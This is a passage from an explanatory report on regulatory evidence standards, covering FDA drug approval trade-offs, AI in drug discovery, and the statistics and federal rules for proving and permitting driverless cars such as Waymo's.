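This pattern doesn't prove much by itself, because patients with advanced cancer need help most urgently and their diseases may offer better scientific opportunities. The economists therefore also looked at blood cancers, where the FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints based on blood and bone marrow tests, so trials can be short even when patients live for years. Companies invested more in these cancers than in others with similar survival. The economists also found that publicly funded researchers, who depend less on patents, favoured patients with short survival less than companies did. Both results are what we would expect if trial length influences companies, and they are harder to explain by urgency or scientific opportunity alone.

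Studies of how long approved medicines took to reach patients leave out this loss, because treatments that no company tests never appear in the data. Budish and his coauthors consider three remedies: surrogate endpoints, targeted subsidies and changes to patents. Surrogate endpoints would shorten the delay most directly, but they are risky. If the FDA had approved pelacarsen because it lowers the cholesterol carrier, patients could have taken it for years without any protection against heart attacks.

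### Medicines designed with AI

As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any medicine that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreed standard for how much of a drug's discovery must involve AI.

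So far, AI has clearly shortened only the work before human trials. The best example is rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's target and design the molecule. The company went from target to preclinical candidate in 18 months, compared with three to four years by traditional methods, according to *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026). Patients' lung capacity improved in an early phase 2 trial, more so at higher doses, but the trial had only 71 patients.

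AI may also be producing candidates that are more likely to pass phase 1. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies using AI had a phase 1 success rate of 75% over the latest three years, substantially higher than at similar companies that didn't use it. They did no better in phase 2, and too few had reached phase 3 to compare. The sample was small, but the pattern makes sense because most of these companies used AI to design a molecule for a target that scientists already knew. A better molecule may be safer and behave more predictably in the body, which is what phase 1 tests, but it won't help patients if the target has little to do with their disease.

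PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more optimistic figure for phase 2, with 45% of candidates from AI-focused companies advancing, compared with 29% across the industry. This figure also rests on limited data, and comparing AI companies with the whole industry is less fair than comparing them with companies of the same size. Roland's comparison is therefore the better guide for now.

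If AI could predict failures before a trial began, it would reduce the largest part of the cost. Several companies now simulate trials with virtual patients, which can take a month or less. In July 2026, BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, gave Reuters its forecasts for a set of prominent trials. Six have since reported results, and the company was right about all but pelacarsen, which it expected to succeed. The record is encouraging but far too short to rely on, since someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about one time in nine.

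Drug companies are also using AI to find patients and prepare trials, but Roland does not yet see development getting faster overall. The 10-year median is a poor test of this, because a typical medicine in it entered human trials around 2015, long before today's AI. Enrolment times are a more current measure, and they got longer in 2025.

Isomorphic Labs, a company that grew out of Google DeepMind, aims to begin its first human trials by the end of 2026, according to Xtalks' *World Clinical Trials Day 2026*. If its first medicine succeeds and takes the current median time, the FDA will approve it around the end of 2036.

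## Whether drug regulators are too slow

The FDA decides how much evidence a company must collect before it can sell a new medicine. Asking for more evidence delays good drugs but keeps more bad ones off the market. Economists and doctors have argued since the 1960s about whether the FDA asks for too much.

### The two errors

A regulator can wrongly approve a drug that harms patients or doesn't work, or wrongly reject or delay one that is safe and effective. For a given set of trial results, it can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. More data can reduce both risks, but patients have to wait while companies collect it.

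Many critics think regulators are too cautious because the public sees the people harmed by bad drugs but not those harmed by delays to good ones. When a harmful drug reaches the market, journalists can find the people it injured. A patient who dies while a good drug is under review looks like anyone else who died of the disease. The economist Alex Tabarrok writes that such patients lie in an "invisible graveyard" (*A Deadly Caution*, FEE, 2015).

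The victims of false approval can be hard to identify too. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but these are so common that nobody could tell which users' heart attacks the drug had caused. Doctors were able to trace birth defects to thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, because the defects were so unusual. And patients waiting for a drug can make themselves visible, as AIDS activists did when they protested outside the FDA in the 1980s.

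### How much proof to ask for

A regulator who wants to minimise harm can compare the expected loss from each decision:

expected loss from approving = (1 − q) × N × c1

expected loss from rejecting = q × N × c2

Here q is the probability that the drug works and N is the number of patients. The harm to each patient is c1 if they take a useless drug with side effects, and c2 if they go without a drug that works. Approval is better when q is greater than c1 / (c1 + c2).

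Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, estimate these harms from American health data, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set c1 at 0.07 for every drug and c2 at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. Mild anaemia has a weight of only 0.005 on the same scale. Suppose each disease has 1,000 patients and a new drug with a 40% chance of working:

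| | Pancreatic cancer | Mild anaemia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss from approving | 42 | 42 |
| Expected loss from rejecting | 284 | 2 |
| Approve if the chance that the drug works is above | 9% | 93% |

The regulator should approve the cancer drug and reject the anaemia drug, although the evidence for both is equally weak.

In practice, regulators set a significance level, which is the chance that a useless drug passes its trial. The usual level is 2.5%. (The 5% risk in the heart pill example covers chance differences in both directions, and only half of them would favour the pill.) Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate which level and trial size together minimise the expected loss, including harm to patients in the trial and the delay from enrolling more of them. These are some of their results:

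| Disease | Harm from going without a working drug (c2) | Best significance level | Patients per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

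The published version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

In the working paper, the best significance level is more lenient than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases. But for 22 of the 25, the best trial is also larger than a standard one, which would need 1,345 patients per group to have a 90% chance of detecting the same effect. A standard trial misses one good drug in ten, and the model counts that as a very harmful mistake. For most diseases, the best trial would therefore require weaker proof but more patients, so it wouldn't necessarily be faster.

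The threshold for pancreatic cancer is probably too low. In the model, a working drug removes the whole burden of the disease, but many cancer drugs add only months of life. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden, the regulator would need to be about 50% sure that it works, rather than 9%.

The model also assumes that half of the drugs in trials work. *Is control of type I error rate needed* (2023) shows that in trials with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, 20% of positive results are false if one drug in five works, and 36% if one in ten does. By the same arithmetic, at the lenient significance level for pancreatic cancer, 22% of approved drugs would be useless if half of those tested work, and 72% if one in ten does.

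A lenient standard might lower the share of tested drugs that work, because it makes weak drugs worth testing. Suppose a trial costs $117 million and approval is worth $1 billion. At a significance level of 2.5%, a company that tests a useless drug can expect only $25 million back, but at 27.9% it can expect $279 million. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) therefore argues that the significance level should depend on the cost of the trial and the profit from approval.

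### The 1962 law

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. After the thalidomide scandal, Congress required proof that drugs work and removed the time limit, although the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 41.5 new compounds a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 law, he fitted a model to the years before it. The model predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He estimated that the drugs patients lost were worth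 much more than the money they saved on useless ones, and that the net harm was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he also found no fall in the share of ineffective drugs.

However, the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that fall and predicts that the number would have recovered without the law, but the model is based on only 15 yearly observations. If the number would instead have stayed at 27 without the law, then the law reduced it by about 11 drugs a year instead of 25.

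Comparing America with Britain provides a check that doesn't depend on the model. America introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. That is a 54% fall relative to Britain. American introductions in the later period were 66% below the model's prediction. Peltzman points out that the British comparison may understate the damage, because British companies also sold drugs in America and the law discouraged them too. The law probably caused much of the fall, though its share is hard to estimate.

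The value of the missing drugs is even harder to estimate. Peltzman inferred a drug's value largely from how much doctors prescribed it, although he reached the same conclusion with expert ratings. Critics replied that prescriptions are a poor guide, because a doctor can't learn from a few patients whether a drug works. After outside experts reviewed the drugs that the FDA had let through between 1938 and 1962, the agency eventually classed about a third of some 3,400 products as ineffective. Peltzman's paper also leaves out any effect of the law on safety.

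### Beta-blockers and the drug lag

The pharmacologist William Wardell, who collected the British figures, called America's delay the "drug lag". His best-known example was beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. One of them, propranolol, went on sale in Britain in 1965. The FDA approved it for irregular heartbeats in 1967, but not for angina until 1973 or for high blood pressure until 1976.

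Another beta-blocker shows why the size of the lag is a poor measure of the harm it does. Practolol seemed to prevent deaths after heart attacks, and Wardell estimated that it could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But it damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Decisive evidence that a beta-blocker saves lives after a heart attack came only in April 1981, from a Norwegian trial of timolol, and the FDA approved timolol for this use in November. The agency can fairly take the blame for the years lost in treating angina and high blood pressure, but most of the wait for a proven heart attack treatment was a wait for proof. (Doctors then took years to prescribe beta-blockers routinely, which is a separate delay.)

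The FDA is no longer slow by international standards. The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* reports that outside experts told the Associated Press the agency's six-to-ten-month reviews are the fastest in the world.

### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in exchange for meeting review deadlines. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees are a better test of the effects of faster reviews than the 1962 law, because they sped up reviews without changing the evidence companies had to supply.

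In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that faster reviews caused the loss of at most 56,000. To get the upper limit on harm, they blamed faster reviews for every later safety withdrawal and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. But they calculated the benefit by converting an economic gain into years of life, so it depends on the dollar value they gave each year. The limit on harm is also only as reliable as the data on how many people the withdrawn drugs injured, and Vioxx, which millions of people took, could change it a lot. A longer review might not have prevented the harm from Vioxx, though, since much of the evidence against it came from trials that finished after its approval.

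Review deadlines may have done more harm than faster review itself. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals cluster just before deadlines and that drugs approved then have more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. An earlier study by Daniel Carpenter had reached a similar conclusion. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the FDA responded with its own figures, which showed no statistically significant difference in withdrawals, and that the researchers rechecked their work and stood by it.

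The earlier study found fewer problems with drugs that missed the deadline. If difficult cases simply took longer, and so ended up near the deadline, those drugs should have been at least as risky. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that his remedy was stable funding and more flexible deadlines, so his findings don't support going back to 33-month reviews. Safety withdrawals affected fewer than 2% of the drugs that the FDA approved from 1950 to 2011, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, so even a large relative increase involves few drugs.

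### Approving first and confirming later

Since 1992, the FDA has also been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, on condition that the company later runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. This has brought some excellent drugs to patients years early. The FDA approved imatinib, for a type of leukaemia, in 2001 based on blood and bone marrow tests, and later results confirmed that it greatly extends life.

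Accelerated approval fails when a drug stays on sale even though its confirmatory trial is late or negative. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks, which the agency took as a sign that babies would be healthier. In 2019 a larger trial found that the drug neither prevented premature births nor improved babies' health, but the FDA didn't get it off the market until 2023. In 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, although nearly all of the agency's outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit too weak. The manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial.

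Once a company can sell a drug, it has little reason to hurry the confirmatory trial, and patients have little reason to join the trial and risk getting a placebo. In 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA require companies to start the trial before approval.

### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best test of how much regulators and companies can speed up development when everyone wants them to. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine that December. The companies still tested it in small groups before large ones, but they overlapped the stages, starting the main trial in July while early results were still coming in. Manufacturers made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the FDA reviewed Pfizer's application in three weeks.

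Companies normally avoid this overlap. Most drugs fail in phase 2, so a company that started the heart pill's $117 million phase 3 trial early would usually waste the money. During the pandemic, governments took over much of this risk. The United States gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and ordered doses from several companies in advance. Pfizer paid for its own trials, but the United States had agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of doses if the vaccine was authorised.

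Money couldn't shorten the three weeks between Pfizer's two doses, or the two months of follow-up for side effects that the FDA required for at least half of the participants. Researchers also had to wait for participants to catch the virus, but that didn't take long because infections were surging and the vaccine worked extremely well. Among some 43,000 participants, 162 who got the placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who got the vaccine. The heart pill trial would need about 820 heart attacks to show a much smaller benefit.

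Even a trial of that size was too small to reveal very rare side effects. The clotting disorder linked to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine became apparent only after millions of people had received it. *Peltzman Revisited*, an update of Peltzman's analysis, still finds that the accelerated approval of the vaccines had enormous net benefits. But the eleven months exclude years of earlier research on related coronaviruses and on the vaccine technology, so a company with a new drug for a disease that progresses slowly couldn't match that speed just by spending more.

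### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the FDA announced vouchers that would cut its review time from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that serve national priorities. Companies submit parts of the application early, and a team of specialists meets for a day to discuss the clinical evidence. The lung cancer drug Hernexeos won accelerated approval for new patients in six weeks, according to BioSpace's *Boehringer Wins Speedy Lung Cancer Approval Under Commissioner’s Priority Program* (2026). Tumours had responded in 76% of such patients in an early trial, and the company still has to confirm the benefit. The FDA took four months to refuse another drug in the programme.

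By November 2026, 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval. These approvals are too recent to show whether the fast reviews missed safety problems. The FDA had awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the programme, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. But the agency said work on the programme continued. A voucher can save at most ten months, only about 8% of a ten-year development.

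Other changes affect the trials themselves. In September 2026, the FDA started a pilot that pairs drug companies with research institutions to begin human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The agency has also drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence and so can need fewer patients.

The largest change to the standard of proof came in February 2026, when the FDA said it would normally require one pivotal trial instead of two. It had already approved roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs on a single trial over the previous five years, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Janet Woodcock, a former head of the agency's drug centre, expects the change to matter mainly for common diseases, because drugs for cancer and rare diseases often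 needed only one trial already.

Requiring a second trial cuts the chance of approving a useless drug from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000, as Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard* explains. But a good drug then has to pass twice. If each trial has a 90% chance of detecting that it works, the chance of a false rejection rises from 10% to 19%. With Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures for diabetes, the expected loss per 1,000 patients is:

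| Share of tested drugs that work | One trial | Two trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| One in ten | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Requiring one trial is better than requiring two if more than about 28% of tested drugs work. The true share is probably well above 28%, since 64% of drugs pass phase 3, so the FDA's change looks reasonable on average. But the calculation covers only errors due to chance. A second trial with different doctors and patients can also expose bias or mistakes in the first, and the FDA can still ask for one if the first has such a weakness or relies on a surrogate endpoint. Companies often run both pivotal trials at the same time, so dropping one may save them more money than time.

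## What it takes to show that driverless cars are safer

The heart pill trial needed 22,800 patients because few people have a heart attack in any two years. Deaths on the road are far rarer. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 7,000 years to cover the average distance per death. A company's cars could therefore be much safer than human drivers for years before anyone could prove that they kill fewer people.

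### Driving without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to prove its safety. The simplest case is a fleet that never kills anyone. If its true death rate is F per mile, the chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is:

(1 − F)^n ≈ e^(−F × n)

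The company wants to rule out that its cars are as deadly as human drivers. At 95% confidence, it has to drive so far that cars that deadly would have at most a 5% chance of causing no deaths. Setting the formula equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives:

miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate

Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is below human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

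A fleet can fail this test even if it is much safer than human drivers, because a single death ends the run:

| Fleet's true death rate | Chance of driving 275 million miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| One fifth | 55% |
| One tenth | 74% |

After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

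### Showing a smaller improvement

A fleet that is only somewhat safer than human drivers will almost certainly cause some deaths over a long distance. The company then has to show that there were fewer than human drivers would have caused, and that the difference wasn't luck. Kalra and Paddock use this formula:

miles = d × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (h − d)²

Here h is the human death rate per mile and d is the fleet's. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a fleet that is no safer than human drivers to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a safer fleet an 80% chance of passing. If the fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, the formula gives a required distance of about 11 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over that distance and the fleet about 99. With only 5 billion miles, the test would falsely reject this safer fleet half the time.

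The formula becomes unreliable when the expected number of deaths is small, a problem that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) also finds in estimates from Volvo and Mobileye, a maker of driving software. For a fleet with an 80% lower death rate, the formula gives 177 million miles. That can't be right, since even a perfect record takes 275 million. The last two rows of this table therefore use exact probabilities instead:

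| Reduction in the death rate | Miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 215 billion |
| 10% | 51 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion |
| 50% | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 580 million |

The company can get an answer much sooner by counting injuries or crashes, which are more common than deaths. To show a 20% improvement, it needs 161 million miles of driving if it counts reported injuries, and 65 million if it counts reported crashes. But crashes are a surrogate endpoint for deaths, like cholesterol in a heart drug trial. A car could avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare mistake that kills someone.

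### The July 2026 study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides the best independent evidence. This study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, compares human drivers with the robotaxis of Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. The study is still a preprint, which the researchers have submitted to a journal.

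The main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Over half of American crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police, but companies running Level 4 vehicles had to report almost any contact to the federal government during the study period, July 2021 to December 2024. One company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

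The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They narrowed these to 736 by excluding incidents that weren't really crashes, didn't happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving, as well as two with too little information.

For each of these incidents, three researchers read the company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name. They considered the type of impact, the damage and any injuries, and always answered yes if an airbag had opened. At least two of them had to agree, and they settled the rest by discussion. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79, and counted both groups as police-reportable.

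Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles in the period, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't use at the time. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, though allowing for chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 60% and 75%.

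| City | Driverless miles | Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

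The Austin result means very little, because one fewer crash would have halved Waymo's rate there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the weaker result in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable, and the study's own figures support this. In San Francisco, 53% of recorded human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so San Francisco's police records probably miss many minor crashes. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, close to the 81% difference across all four cities.

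Waymo's cars also rarely caused the crashes they were in. The researchers judged that the Waymo was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Their crash rate with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only three crashes.

The study's result depends heavily on how the researchers judged the companies' accounts. Waymo reported 372 incidents in driverless operation. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But the researchers dismissed 308 of them as too minor, and they would have to be wrong about 139 of those for Waymo's rate to match that of human drivers.

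Some of the reports mention police involvement, which allows a rough check. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the incidents that the researchers dismissed. If the same share of Waymo's dismissed incidents belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. So the exact figure of 68% is uncertain, but misjudged incidents are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

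### Why the study can't settle deaths

Human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, would cause about 0.55 deaths in 50 million miles. Waymo reported no fatal crashes in the period, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 58% chance of the same record.

The national death rate is an imperfect benchmark for city streets. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, we would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a one in three chance of having none. The study therefore doesn't show whether Waymo's cars kill more or fewer people than human drivers do.

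### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers many more miles. Its driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
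| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Any airbag opened | About 440 | About 80 |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |

These are reductions of 82%, 82% and 95%. The last row matters most, because the number of severe crashes is now large enough to rule out luck as the explanation. If Waymo's estimate for human drivers is right, the reduction is at least 85%, even allowing generously for chance. But the row combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show directly whether the cars kill fewer people.

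Waymo's researchers have also published peer-reviewed studies using similar methods. One covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Outside experts checked the methods of those papers, but their review did not cover the newest totals.

Waymo makes two debatable adjustments when it estimates how often human drivers would crash. First, it assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the expected number. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to serious injuries, so the 95% figure doesn't depend on it. Second, Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which often have more crashes than the city as a whole. This is sensible, but it makes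 the results depend on how well Waymo's model estimates the risk in each area.

Waymo's total had been just over 220 million miles at the end of March, according to Quartz (2026), so the fleet now drives around 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would reach 580 million miles in early 2028. If its cars really have an 80% lower death rate, Waymo would then have a good chance of proving that their rate is below the national average. Growth could bring the date forward. Kalra and Paddock's figures for the miles needed still hold, but their estimates in years assumed a fleet of only 100 cars.

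### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars may have driven on easier roads. Teoh and colleagues left human crashes on freeways out of the comparison, but they couldn't match the remaining roads exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Low speeds make injuries less likely, so this could explain part of the gap in injury crashes. Waymo's adjustment for location partly corrects for this, and it improves the company's results in San Francisco, where injury crashes were 90% lower.

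No adjustment can show how the cars will perform on roads they haven't used. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) links to news that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. A study of city streets couldn't have revealed that fault. New software can also introduce faults, so millions of safe miles with an earlier version are weaker evidence about the current one.

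The average human driver is the right benchmark for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent, as long as they replace a typical mix of drivers. But it may be too low a standard for a careful driver deciding whether to take one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, by Kalra and Paddock's figures. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average, Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study would still be 37% lower than theirs, and its rate of serious crashes would be about 90% lower on the company's own figures.

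About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This lowers the injury figures for a reason unrelated to how well the cars drive, but it doesn't affect the count of all crashes.

The lack of data from other companies is a harder objection to answer. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the same data. Without its mileage, nobody can tell whether its crash rate was higher or lower than that of human drivers. We can therefore conclude little about driverless cars in general from the evidence on Waymo. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its miles by month and place,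 which would fix the problem at little cost.

### Whether to allow cars that are only slightly safer

Even with perfect data, regulators would have to decide how much safer a driverless car should be before they allow it. In *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, using 500 scenarios with different rates of adoption and improvement. In the model, allowing the cars early saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in all of them over 30, and in some scenarios it saved hundreds of thousands more, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

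Most of that gain comes from getting much safer cars sooner. Suppose 35,000 people die on American roads each year, and driverless cars come to do half of all driving. If they are 10% safer, they save 1,750 lives a year. If they are 90% safer, they save 15,750. So if using the slightly safer cars early brings the much safer ones forward, it saves another 14,000 lives for each year gained.

The result therefore depends on how much driverless cars must be used before they improve. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that the cars could improve quickly without widespread use. Waymo's record is evidence against this. By the end of 2024, its driverless cars had covered about one sixty-thousandth of the distance that Americans drive in a year, and they already crashed much less often than human drivers. If a company can learn most of what it needs from a small fleet, as it may, waiting for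 a 75% improvement would cause fewer extra deaths than the model estimates. But Waymo is only one company, and others may need more miles.

A regulator would also struggle to apply a 10% rule. Proving that driverless cars cause 10% fewer deaths per mile takes 51 billion miles of driving, and proving the same improvement in reported crashes takes about 290 million. Cars that are only slightly safer could increase total deaths by making people travel more, since an 11% increase in driving would cancel a 10% reduction in deaths per mile. A few terrible crashes could also turn the public against the technology and delay the safer cars that follow.

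These objections are weaker against cars that already have a strong safety record. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have about ten fewer crashes that cause a serious injury or death per 50 million miles than human drivers would. A regulator who banned the cars until they were proven to cause fewer deaths would lose that benefit and prevent the driving that could provide the proof. Kalra and Paddock instead recommend pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. For example, regulators could let a fleet grow in steps and check its injury record before each one.

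## Who must permit driverless cars, and how much delay that explains

The FDA approves drugs for the whole country, but no agency does the same for driving software. Federal regulators set rules for the vehicle, and states decide whether it can carry passengers without a driver, so the same robotaxi can be legal in Phoenix and illegal in Washington. Most cities have less power over this than their residents expect.

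### Federal rules for the vehicle

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes and mirrors. Manufacturers certify that their own models meet these standards, so they don't need approval in advance. Waymo adds its system to ordinary cars and keeps the steering wheel and pedals, so the cars still meet the standards. A company that wants to leave out the controls needs an exemption, and the law caps exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

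Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, won the first exemption for a paid service in July 2026 (The Straits Times, *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*). Its vehicle has two benches that face each other and no steering wheel, and the company's petition covered eight standards that assume a human driver (ConsumerAffairs, *Amazon’s Zoox wins limited federal approval for its autonomous vehicle*). Cruise sought an exemption for a similar shuttle but never got one (Levin, *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*).

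So far the cap has held back very few vehicles. Zoox had a fleet of 105 that summer, and the exemption lets it add 5,000 over two years. The cap would matter much more to a company that wants to mass-produce cars without manual controls, as Tesla does with its Cybercab. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

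NHTSA does most of its work on driving software after the cars are on the road. Companies must report crashes, and the agency can press them to recall vehicles with a dangerous fault. Before the June 2026 recall over construction zones, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Such a recall usually means a software update, so it causes little delay by itself. NHTSA expects to write its first safety standards for driving software by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029.

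An old rule can also block a new technology by accident. Truck drivers must put warning markers on the road around a broken-down truck, which in effect requires a person on board. Two companies asked in 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead, and the government refused. One of them, Aurora, won a waiver in October 2025 after going to court but must renew it every three months, according to Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026).

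Congress has tried for almost ten years to write national rules for driverless vehicles. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. A new bill with the same name was pending in a House committee in 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Another committee voted 62–2 in May for a highway bill that included rules for driverless trucks. The full House never voted on it, and by early December Congress was expected to extend the existing highway law instead (Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*). Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

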